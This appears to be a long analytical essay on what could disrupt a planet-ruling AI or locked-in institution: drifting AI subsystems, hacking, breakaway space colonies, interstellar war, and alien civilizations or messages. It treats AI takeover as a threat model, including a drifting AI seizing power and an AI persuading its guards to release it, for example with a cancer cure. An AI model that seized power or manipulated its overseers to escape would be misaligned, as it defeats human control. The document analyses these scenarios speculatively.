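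Continued progress would protect the institution against old copies of its models. If the ability of its models doubled every 4.5 months, a copy hidden for five years would be about 10,000 times weaker than the newest one (2^(60/4.5)). But if the institution halted progress to keep its own goals from drifting, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest it could, the copy would be nearly as strong relative to the newest model as on the day someone hid it. Anyone secretly building a rival AI would also have a fixed target to catch up with.

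A part of the system that drifts already has access to computers and perhaps to weapons, so it doesn't need a hiding place or a lead. Frequent resets and checks by other agents should stop a single faulty agent, but they work less well against a flaw that all the copies share. An AI that drifted could resemble Satsuma, which was a subject of the shogunate until it had the weapons and allies to change the government.

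Finnveden and colleagues name hacking as the main uncertainty. It would be the quickest way for a rival with few resources to get more, since the rival could turn the institution's own machines against it.

Recent evidence on cybersecurity is mixed. In June 2026, 21 major organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI is finding flaws on a large scale. Defenders who get the best AI first can repair their systems before anyone else can attack them, and a dominant institution would always get it first. But the Firefox attacks show that a slower rival can use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. An institution that controlled the world's software could deliver repairs without announcing them. That would help against someone secretly building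 a rival AI, but much less against a part of the system that had helped write the repairs.

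## Space colonies as the outsider

A ruler of Earth could bomb the building that housed a rival AI. It would have much less power over a colony around another star, because news of a revolt would take years to arrive and a fleet would take longer. Under Bostrom's definition, a world government is not a singleton if there are independent colonies within reach. Unlike the Mexica, who did nothing to bring about the arrival of their outsider, a planet-wide AI that sent out settlers might create its own.

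A radio signal from Earth takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. It takes 4.2 years to reach Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. The blog essay *Distributed Galactic Governance* (2025) concludes that nobody could govern a whole galaxy from one place.

Much shorter delays may be enough to break up an empire. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites, in a footnote, Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Britain fought the Opium War with delays near this limit, and Elliot collected the ransom for Canton after London had dismissed him. By this standard a government on Earth could hold Mars, but the delay to Proxima Centauri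 is about 17 times this limit.

Mars would still have some protection. With present rockets, the trip takes six to nine months, and good launch dates come about every 26 months. An AI with better rockets could shorten the trip, so a colony on Mars would be more like a distant province than an outsider.

### A colony that breaks away

Suppose a colony ten light-years away declares independence in year 0. The center learns of it in year 10. A fleet launched at once arrives in year 20 if it travels at almost the speed of light, or in year 30 if it travels at half the speed of light.

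The table shows how large the colony's economy would be by then, compared with its size in year 0. The 3% rate is roughly the world economy's annual growth in recent decades, and the 30% rate represents an economy in which machines build more machines.

| Growth per year | Year 10, when the news arrives | Year 20, the earliest a fleet can arrive | Year 30, when a fleet at half light speed arrives |
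| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 30% | 14 times | 190 times | 2,600 times |

The center's economy grows too, but its fleet stops growing when it leaves. Suppose the center's economy is 1,000 times the colony's in year 0, both grow at the same rate, and the center spends 1% of its economy on a fleet that leaves in year 10 and arrives in year 20. Measured in multiples of the colony's original economy, at 3% growth the fleet is worth about 13 and meets a colony worth 1.8, an advantage of about seven to one. At 30% growth, the fleet is worth 138 and the colony 190. If the fleet travels at half the speed of light, it arrives in year 30, when the colony's economy is worth 19 times as much as the fleet.

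No colony could spend its whole economy on defense, so the center's real odds would be better than these figures suggest. But the colony could hide its revolt by sending the usual reports home. The Daoguang emperor believed Yishan's false reports of victory, although Canton was only two weeks away by courier.

Even a successful fleet might not help. A commenter on one of Hanson's posts asked why governors and garrisons around distant stars would obey orders from home when the center could hardly replace or resupply them. An AI could handle this problem better than any earlier ruler by sending copies of itself, provided the copies kept its goals.

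### Whether colonies would keep their founders' goals

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models space colonization, assuming that each colony acts on its own and that colonists' values vary or change. Colonists send out ships, which he calls seeds. A seed that reaches an unoccupied star grows into a colony, which sends out more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it belongs to whoever lands first. Over time, the colonists who spread fastest occupy the frontier, whatever the founders wanted.

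Suppose each seed flies ten light-years at half the speed of light, which takes 20 years. Colonies that spend 30 years building before they launch move the frontier ten light-years every 50 years. Colonies that spend 20 years building move it that far every 40 years. After a thousand light-years, the faster line arrives a thousand years earlier and finds the stars empty.

But a colony that launches earlier has fewer resources for building seeds, and many seeds die on the way. Hanson finds that this sets the limit. At the very front, on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony, and the colonists use nearly everything they have for speed.

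Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, disagreed on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012). He imagined a race between "Locusts", who care only about expanding, and "Eudaimonians", who want to fill star systems with happy people. The Eudaimonians could expand almost exactly as fast by waiting to create the happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies. Their probes would need a few extra instructions, which might make up a billionth of the data and slow the probes by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, they would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind.

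Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable, so the Locusts run out of room before such a small handicap matters. If there were always more space to claim, the handicap would eventually be fatal. Shulman adds that error correction makes mutation far rarer in computers than in animals. A commenter, apparently Hanson, agreed that this could work but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program patience into a probe than to find a patient human.

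Finnveden and colleagues agree with Shulman. They think a civilization could remain locked in even after spreading across many galaxies too far apart to communicate. If two of its branches met again after developing different habits, they could settle their differences by a procedure that their founders had fixed in advance and each branch had preserved exactly.

The disagreement is mostly about Hanson's assumptions, which he said were not the only reasonable ones. Selection requires variation, and Hanson (2008) wrote that the character of our descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton that controlled the first departures would be about as coordinated as possible, so his model fits a scramble among rival settlers much better than settlement controlled by a singleton.

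The number of generations also matters. According to *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, selection could have a large effect in Hanson's model because settlers make short hops and pass through many generations. If each probe flew very far, there would be few generations and much less chance for change.

Shulman is probably right about stored data, but he says less about how colonies would interpret it. Two colonies with identical instructions could learn different things over ten thousand years and disagree about what the instructions required. A fixed procedure for settling disputes would help only if both still accepted its result. Even very reliable copying may not be reliable enough for a large civilization. If each of 1,000 colonies has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going astray, the chance that at least one does is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

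The effect of one colony going rogue depends on when it happens. A rogue colony at the frontier can expand to unsettled stars, but one that goes rogue after its neighbors have settled everything would have to take territory from them.

### Forbidding departure, settling first or sending a guard

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that a strong world government would be tempted to ban interstellar colonization. People would have given the government power to manage problems such as overpopulation, economic competition and changing values, and independent colonies could undo this by allowing what it had restricted. Colonies could also outcompete industries at home, and they would lower the status of the people in charge. The government could try to control colonies tightly, but Hanson thinks this would be very hard, since one lasting failure of control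 could cancel all the successes.

He develops the idea in Overcoming Bias' *Our Likely Future Filter*, which describes four long-run outcomes:

- Fairly free expeditions settle other stars. Earth may soon have to contest control of its own planet with their strange and powerful descendants.
- A catastrophe ends civilization, and nothing replaces it in the half billion years that Earth has left to support advanced life.
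- Expeditions leave under permanent restrictions that stop them from ever challenging Earth. Hanson thinks this is "crazy hard".
- An entrenched world government stops anyone from leaving.

Of the last three, he thinks the entrenched government is the most likely. Once there was nothing left to invent, it would only have to keep its existing powers and wouldn't need to be flexible or innovative. One commenter doubted that any of these outcomes could last half a billion years. This is a reasonable objection to the ban in particular, which would fail if anyone managed to leave even once.

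Hanson himself prefers the free expeditions and presents the ban as a danger. His argument about motives is still plausible for an AI ruler, and perhaps stronger, because an AI that cared only about staying in power would give up little by staying home. Tokugawa Japan is a partial precedent. The shoguns forbade their subjects to travel abroad, and no community of exiles came back to attack them, but the ban could not stop Perry, who came from a power that already existed outside Japan. A ban on leaving Earth would likewise offer no protection from a power already beyond it.

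The ruler could also settle space before anyone else did. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that unauthorized travel would probably stop being dangerous once the ruler had sent out its own colonists and controlled every resource within reach. The new risk is that the ruler would have to trust those colonists.

Forethought proposes policing space colonies by putting a "nightwatchman" on every probe that leaves the solar system. This superintelligent AI would keep overwhelming military superiority in the new colony and stop ships from leaving unless they carried a copy of it. It would also enforce a short code against seizing other people's stars, creating astronomical amounts of suffering, or doing anything that could destroy the universe. The residents would otherwise govern themselves. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and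 enforces contracts.

This plan is meant for a civilization with many different societies, but a singleton could use the same method to keep control of its colonies. A great advantage is that the method needs no orders from home. Forethought warns against sending probes first and guards later, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a guard that arrived late, which was the center's problem in the example above.

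The guards would have to be almost perfect, because Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and all of the future, to be well below one. One bug could affect every colony if all the guards were identical, but making them all different would raise the chance that at least one had a flaw. Forethought would probably oppose the whole plan if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code.

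The plan also lets "legitimate authorities" update the guards' rules so that the guards can learn about new dangers. Anyone who could forge an update would have Pizarro's advantage at Cajamarca, though a forged update would take as long as a real one to reach the colonies.

### War between the stars

A lost colony is a threat only if it can do harm from a distance. A setting is *defense-dominant* if holding territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) that war between galaxies would be strongly defense-dominant, though he cautioned that he is not a physicist. He imagined a civilization using the resources of the whole Milky Way and an equally advanced enemy in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away.

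Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours explained the argument in a 2026 video. Giant lasers, one of the attacker's three kinds of weapon, give no warning because their light arrives at the same time as any news that they were fired. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.

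The second weapon is a projectile traveling at close to the speed of light. It can steer toward a target as it approaches, but the light from its launch arrives first. If it travels at 90% of light speed, the defender could have more than 250,000 years of warning. A small sideways push would send the projectile into empty space, so the defender would not have to destroy it.

Invasion fleets are the weakest option because they have to slow down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes a passage from Millidge's essay that explains why. The ships must carry fuel for braking, which they also have to accelerate. Their engines would point toward the enemy during braking, making them visible for thousands of years. Magnetic sails would need no fuel, but friction would make them glow.

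A careful defender would take apart its stars for fuel and spread out into billions of moving habitats. Millidge compares attacking it to "trying to punch holes in a fog". He concludes that an attacker would use more resources in the war than it could gain, unless it found a young civilization that was unprepared. He also allows that an attacker might hate the other civilization enough not to care about its own losses.

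An anonymous physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, raises nine objections but accepts that his conclusion probably survives. The most important one concerns lasers, because every beam spreads:

Radius of the spot = 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the mirror

An infrared beam with a wavelength of one micrometer, sent from Andromeda by a mirror 1,000 km wide, would be about 29 million km in radius when it arrived. Focusing it to the few hundred kilometers Millidge claimed would take a mirror, or a group of mirrors working as one, about 100 million km wide. The reviewer says the mirror would need to be at least a thousand times wider than that, but the formula gives that result for microwaves, not infrared light. Either way, the attacker's best weapon is much worse than Millidge claimed.

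The reviewer also thinks Millidge made deflecting projectiles sound too easy. Pushing a million-ton projectile 100 km aside in the last hour or so would take about 10²⁰ joules, roughly two months of the world's current energy use. The attacker would still need about a million times as much energy, roughly 10²⁶ joules, to accelerate the same projectile to 90% of light speed.

A more damaging objection is that Millidge assumes the two sides are equal. Most real encounters are unequal, and his second exception shows how much that could matter.

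His setting is also a poor guide to a war between Earth and its own colony. At ten light-years, the same 1,000-km mirror would focus its light on a spot about 115 km in radius. A projectile at 90% of light speed would arrive only about 13 months after the light from its launch. When the attacker's laser beam arrived, the information used to aim it would be 20 years old instead of 5 million. People who had spread out into moving habitats might still find defense easier, but a planet would be in serious danger.

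Other writers expect space to be violent. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in his book *Dark Skies* (2020), argues that space expansion would make catastrophic war more likely. For example, technology that can steer asteroids away from Earth could also steer them toward it. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that colonization would produce many civilizations with different bodies, values and technologies, too far apart for any government to keep the peace among them. Each would have reason to fear the others and might strike first. This reasoning holds only if striking first benefits the attacker, and Millidge thinks it usually would not. But based on the ten-light-year figures, Torres's argument is stronger for neighboring stars than for galaxies.

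If defense is much easier than attack, a singleton that had spread out would have little to fear from a lost colony, but it could not retake the colony either. It would no longer be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, though it might last just as long. Because it could not regain control later, it would have strong reason to install guards before a colony departed. A ruler that stayed on Earth would get little of this protection. Wiblin points out that a civilization is at its most vulnerable when it lives on a single planet, because an enemy could predict the planet's orbit billions of years ahead.

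If attack is easier than defense, one hostile colony could destroy the center. The center could threaten its colonies with the same weapons, which might keep them obedient until they could strike back. After that, the center's safety would depend on mutual fear. A ruler who expected this would probably let nobody leave the planet.

A colony could also be dangerous without fighting. Perry's ships never shelled Edo, but the shogunate fell in the crisis they set off. A colony could send arguments, inventions and software to Earth at the speed of light using few resources, and defenses against projectiles would not stop them. Loyal AI agents would be harder to turn against the center than the lords of Satsuma and Chōshū were. But a center that refused messages from its colonies would also miss any warnings they sent.

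### The first industry in space

Space might also matter much earlier, while rivals on Earth are still competing to rule it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that in its second stage, the settlement of the solar system, one competitor might outgrow the rest of the world by seizing resources in space. A commenter named Tom doubted that this stage adds much. He guessed that Earth has so much room for growth that accelerating growth would give the leader a decisive advantage before anyone went to space. The author replied that space might have its own first-mover advantages, such as the chance to shut everyone else out.

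The sunlight that reaches Earth carries nearly 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses, enough for about 13 doublings. Someone on Earth who doubled humanity's energy use every year would need all of that sunlight in about 13 years, and the waste heat and loss of farmland would be intolerable long before that. A competitor with industry in space could keep growing, because the Sun's whole output would allow about 44 doublings.

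Tom's objection is still a good one, because thirteen doublings are a factor of about 9,000, and a competitor could take over the world with a much smaller lead. Space would be decisive mainly if several competitors reached Earth's limits at about the same time. Even then, a head start would be temporary unless the leader kept the others from launching. If output doubled every year, a competitor that started two years late would remain a quarter of the leader's size.

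The time needed to build in space also matters. A Dyson swarm is a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun, large enough to capture much of its light. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* cites a 2013 paper that estimated that building one by taking Mercury apart would take about 36 years. The post gives its own range of roughly 20 to 60 years and acknowledges in a comment that the paper did not account for refining materials or building infrastructure. On any of these estimates, rivals on Earth would have years to react. Early factories in orbit or on the Moon would be few and easy to find, and several countries have shown that they can destroy satellites.

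As of October 2026, nobody has begun to build a space colony, and no factory in space can build another factory. The only people living off Earth are the crews of two space stations in low orbit, who depend on food and spare parts from the ground. More than ten thousand working satellites are also in space, along with a few robots on the Moon and Mars.

The military presence is modest too. In *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, a discussion published by CSIS, a Washington research center, one speaker noted that the United States and China both have space planes, and that nearly every country surveyed has some form of electronic warfare but far fewer have the more escalatory weapons. An AI that came to rule the planet in the next few years would therefore face no colonies, and it would control every launch site that colonists could use to leave.

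## Alien civilizations as the outsider

A world government could forbid space travel and hunt for rival AIs, but it could not stop life from arising around other stars. Finnveden and colleagues therefore make aliens the main exception to their claim that a dominant institution could prevent anyone else from disrupting it, since aliens "could at first contact already be more powerful" than an institution from Earth. The institution would protect itself by watching people and controlling what they build. But an alien civilization might have been building for hundreds of millions of years before anyone on Earth noticed it, and the institution could not have controlled that work, just as the Mexica could not control Spanish shipbuilding before 1517.

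The danger depends on how close the nearest alien civilization is and how soon it could arrive. Nobody has observed one, so every estimate relies on indirect evidence, mainly when humans appeared and the fact that the sky looks empty.

### Why humanity might be early

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, roughly half the Sun's lifetime. This seemed a coincidence, because he saw no link between the speed of evolution and the burning of stars. If evolution usually needed much less time, humans should have appeared on a younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually needs far more, and that humans are a rare success. He attributed this to what he called hard steps, which intelligent life requires. His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes them as "against the odds within the allowed time." The origins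 of life and of complex cells are popular candidates.

The chance that a planet completes *n* hard steps within a time *T* grows as *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times (2⁶) as likely to complete them. Cancer follows the same rule. Most human cancers need six or seven mutations in a single cell, each very unlikely within a lifetime. But a body has about 30 trillion cells, and some 40% of people get cancer.

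*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimated the number of steps from Earth's history. When all the steps succeed, they tend to fall at about equal intervals, however difficult each one is. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, out of a total of 5.4 billion. If *n* steps divide the total into *n* + 1 equal gaps, a gap of 1.1 billion years implies about four steps, and a gap of 0.4 billion implies twelve or thirteen. The paper uses six as a middle value and treats three to twelve as plausible.

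Humanity seems to have appeared oddly early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times as long. If planets around these stars can support advanced life, the extra time makes them far more likely to produce it. More than 99% of advanced life should then appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

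Hanson and colleagues explain why humanity appears so early by proposing a deadline for new civilizations to arise. Suppose that some civilizations, which they call *grabby*, expand fast, visibly change the regions they hold and keep new civilizations from arising there. Once grabby civilizations have filled the universe, nobody else can evolve in an empty region, as humans did. Humanity is early compared with all the civilizations that could have arisen in a universe that stayed empty forever, but not compared with those that arise before the deadline.

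### From a date to a distance

Two of the model's three parameters are the power *n*, which determines how quickly grabby civilizations become more common, and their overall birth rate. Hanson and colleagues estimate the birth rate by assuming that today is a typical date for a grabby civilization to start. They think the date is evidence even if humans never become grabby, and compare this to guessing a strange planet's gravity from how high you feel you could jump, without jumping.

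The third parameter is the speed of expansion. Suppose a civilization starts a billion light-years away, and ignore the expansion of the universe. If it spreads at half the speed of light, its light arrives after one billion years and its ships after two billion, so people here could watch it coming for a billion years. At 90% of light speed, the ships arrive only about 110 million years after the light. Slow civilizations should therefore be easy to see, and most would look far larger than the full Moon. Astronomers see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light.

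They estimate that such civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies they assume, a territory of that size would be roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light-years across. Humanity's descendants would meet a neighbor in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The table gives the meeting times for two of their scenarios.

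| Chance of having met aliens | Half light speed, power of 6 | Three quarters of light speed, power of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 490 million years | 190 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 880 million years |

The Mexica had about two years' warning of their outsiders, the Tokugawa had about ten and the Qing had 46. Six million years is about twenty times the age of our species.

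The importance of this risk depends on how long the institution is meant to last. A 1% chance spread over six million years is about 1 in 6 million per century. An institution meant to last a million years could tolerate a far higher risk, but for one meant to last a trillion years, this risk is more than 2,000 times too high.

The times in the table are for a civilization that expands and meets its neighbor partway. An institution that kept everyone on Earth would have about twice as long, because the aliens would have to cross the whole distance. But when they arrived, it would have one planet against their thousands or millions of galaxies.

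### Two ways to reason from our own existence

Tristan Cook rebuilt the model in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) and found that the answer depends heavily on what we can infer from our own existence. Philosophers disagree about this kind of inference, which they call anthropic reasoning. Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, while under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you reason as if you were picked from all possible observers, which favors universes with more observers like you.

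Suppose that two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the first, only one civilization ever arises, at a date and on a planet like ours. In the second, 10,000 arise, and 1,000 of them are like ours in both respects. SIA favors the second universe by 1,000 to 1 because it contains 1,000 times as many civilizations like ours. SSA, applied to civilizations, favors the first by 10 to 1 because every civilization there is like ours, compared with a tenth of those in the second.

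Cook tried three sets of starting assumptions about how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve. With SIA, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1% in all three. With SSA, applied to civilizations that have not yet become grabby, it was 64%, 85% or 92%. Hanson's group had implicitly used this version of SSA and concluded that grabby aliens exist, one of their main results, which Cook could not reproduce.

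Even in a universe that SIA favors, a ruler of Earth would have plenty of time before aliens arrived. In one of Cook's examples, about 7,000 grabby civilizations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe and spread at 80% of light speed. They already hold 22% of that volume, but the median time until one becomes visible from Earth is 1.5 billion years, and the chance of that happening in the next hundred years is about one in twenty million.

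### Reasons to doubt the estimates

In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Cook's assumptions put the median limit on how long a planet can stay habitable at about 10 billion years, while Hanson gives the actual median lifetime as 5,000 billion. Cook's assumptions also gave little weight to large numbers of hard steps. Under these assumptions, humanity's date is unsurprising. But Hanson concedes that short-lived planets or very few hard steps would explain the date as well as grabby aliens do.

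The dispute is therefore largely about planets around red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that last longest. These planets may be barren because flares hit them or because one side always faces the star. If so, our date is unremarkable. If they can support advanced life, Cook agrees that even SSA points strongly to grabby aliens. Astronomers could learn more about whether these planets are habitable, but for now our date is only weak evidence of neighbors.

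Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They think humans may have appeared late because Earth only recently became habitable for them. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and the air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 9% of Earth's history. Steps that seem to have happened once, such as the origin of complex cells, may have happened several times, with the other lineages later dying out, or the first lineage to succeed may have crowded out the rest.

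Mills and his coauthors do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and they allow that the rise of oxygen may itself have been a lucky event. If they are right, Hanson's argument from our early date loses its basis. But civilizations like ours should then arise more often, which would make the empty sky harder to explain.

*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) assumes only that galaxies occasionally produce something that spreads and makes the places it reaches uninhabitable, such as self-copying machines. It does not include hard steps. If these machines travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could have started spreading 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one galaxy in a million producing them would be enough to fill half the universe by now. If they travel near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

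Such machines must therefore be extremely rare, or we must live in one of the remaining gaps. Kipping shows how SIA would choose between these possibilities. Let λ be the rate at which galaxies produce the machines, and let *k* be a number that depends on their speed and the time they have had. If civilizations like ours arise in proportion to λ, then:

Number of observers ∝ λ × e^(−kλ)

The first factor grows because more civilizations arise, and the second shrinks because the machines leave them less room. The product is largest at *k*λ = 1, when the machines have filled about 63% of the universe. This is close to Hanson's 40 to 50%, but Kipping presents it as a rough guide. He notes that under SSA, we can infer almost nothing about how full the universe is from our existence alone.

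We may also be alone. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how multiplying best guesses can easily mislead people into expecting other civilizations. Suppose a star must meet nine conditions to produce a civilization, and the best guess for the probability of each is 0.1. Multiplying the guesses gives one chance in a billion per star, or about 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy would then be only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

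But suppose each probability could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The galaxy is then empty about 21% of the time, because a few very low values are enough to make civilizations extremely rare. Sandberg and colleagues combined published estimates in a similar way and found a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They think scientists' real uncertainty is much larger than the published estimates suggest, especially about the origin of life.

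A planet-wide AI might therefore have no alien outsider, but it could hardly be sure. The sky would look just as empty if civilizations were approaching at nearly the speed of light. They might also be hard to see at any speed, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that their speed estimate would fail in that case, and they propose that astronomers look for faint circular borders in the sky. In their model the time until contact does not depend on the speed, since slower civilizations would be closer together. But an AI that expected hundreds of millions of years of warning might get none.

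### When the galaxies drift out of reach

The danger from civilizations outside our own group of galaxies will eventually end, because the accelerating expansion of the universe is carrying such groups apart. Cook, drawing on the work of the philosopher Toby Ord, calculates that travel between groups will become impossible in about 150 billion years, whatever the speed of the ships. Galaxies that gravity holds together, such as the Milky Way and Andromeda, will stay within reach of one another. Even today, anyone leaving Earth could affect only about 4.5% of the volume of the observable universe.

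An institution that lasted a trillion years would therefore face visitors from other groups only during the first 15% of its life. After that, outsiders could come only from its own group, where new life might still evolve. Any colonies it had founded in other groups would also become unreachable, and each could be a singleton in its own region.

The limit is also no reason to hurry. Cook calculates that if humanity expanded at half the speed of light, a delay of 100 years would reduce the volume it could reach by about 0.0000019%. A ruler could spend centuries making its AI agents reliable before sending any out, and lose almost none of that volume.

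### A message instead of a fleet

An alien power could also do harm from home by sending a message. The astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned argued in 2018 that nobody could be certain of making a complex message from space safe. Such a message might need a computer to read it and might contain a program, perhaps an entire AI. They concluded that even on an isolated computer on the Moon, an AI could talk its guards into releasing it, for example by offering a cure for cancer. They still favored reading a message if one came, because they thought the risk was very small and the possible benefit very large.

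The economist Wim Naudé is more worried. His *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that any advanced civilization we met would probably be an AI. A hostile one could broadcast code that took over the computers of whoever downloaded it, or instructions for a bomb disguised as something useful.

Estimates of this risk are very rough. In 2022 Matthew Barnett estimated a 0.1 to 0.2% chance that the search for alien signals would directly cause human extinction in the next thousand years, though he said the figure was not robust. Cook finds a negligible chance that light from a grabby civilization will first reach Earth in that time, even under SIA. He thinks most of the remaining risk comes from civilizations whose light already reaches Earth but which our telescopes have missed.

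A quieter civilization nearby could also send a message, but Hanson's model makes this unlikely unless almost no civilizations become grabby. If quiet civilizations last a million years, they would have to outnumber grabby ones by more than ten million to one for us to expect even one other active in our galaxy today.

An AI that ruled the planet could control every radio telescope and delete suspicious signals unread. It would be in more danger if it were curious enough to read them, or if its agents were identical, since a message that corrupted one could corrupt them all. The nearest parallel in the four histories is the Christian tract that inspired the Taiping Rebellion, which had such a large effect because the countryside was already desperate. A message from space would probably also do serious damage only if the AI already had a weakness.

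Replying could be riskier than listening. Jared Diamond warned that aliens might "kill, infect, dissect, conquer, displace or enslave us," as people have done to those they discovered. Naudé argues for silence with a simple game. Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and a stronger civilization that hears the broadcast can reply, stay silent or strike. If it strikes, Earth loses everything and the attacker removes a possible future threat. Every other outcome is worth zero to both sides. The stronger civilization would therefore strike, so Earth does best to keep quiet.

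Naudé's conclusion follows almost entirely from the values his game sets to zero. The game gives contact no value, although the Dutch and the Japanese traded for more than two centuries. It also gives attacking no downside, although he concedes that an attack could reveal the attacker's position to others. If attacking across space takes as many resources as Millidge thinks, striking first looks much less attractive. Naudé also recommends developing AI faster as a precaution against aliens. If contact is hundreds of millions of years away, gaining a few years on Earth would make no noticeable difference, and the haste could make the AI more dangerous.

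### Powers that never arrive

In his 2024 paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might have reason to heed powers it will never meet. He considers the possibility of a "cosmic host," one or more beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scales. The host might consist of advanced alien civilizations, superintelligences elsewhere, a god, or beings who are running our world as a simulation, and it may have settled on norms of conduct. Bostrom thinks people may have moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that respects these norms, and he warns against insisting that human norms prevail at any cost.

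If the host were simulating our world, obeying it would be prudent, because it could intervene whenever it liked. It is harder to see why anyone should obey a power that can't affect them. One possible reason is evidential cooperation in large worlds. Suppose that somewhere far away, an AI reasons almost exactly as you do and faces a similar choice. If you decide to respect its interests, that is evidence that it has decided to respect yours, even though neither of you can affect the other. Both of you might then do better by cooperating than by ignoring each other.

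Finnveden and colleagues mention this idea as a possible limit on their argument. If it is sound, institutions that kept studying philosophy might end up behaving similarly, whatever goals their founders gave them. Only an institution that refused to investigate such questions could then lock in any goals it chose.

The reasoning is controversial, since many philosophers hold that a choice should depend only on what it can cause. Even someone who accepts it would have to guess what the distant AIs want. Moctezuma offered the Spaniards yearly tribute without knowing what would satisfy them, and he had scouts who could describe them. A ruler that tried to please a cosmic host would have no scouts, and it might harm its subjects by following norms that nobody holds. A superintelligence could probably judge these questions better than people can, which is a reason not to fix the answers in advance.
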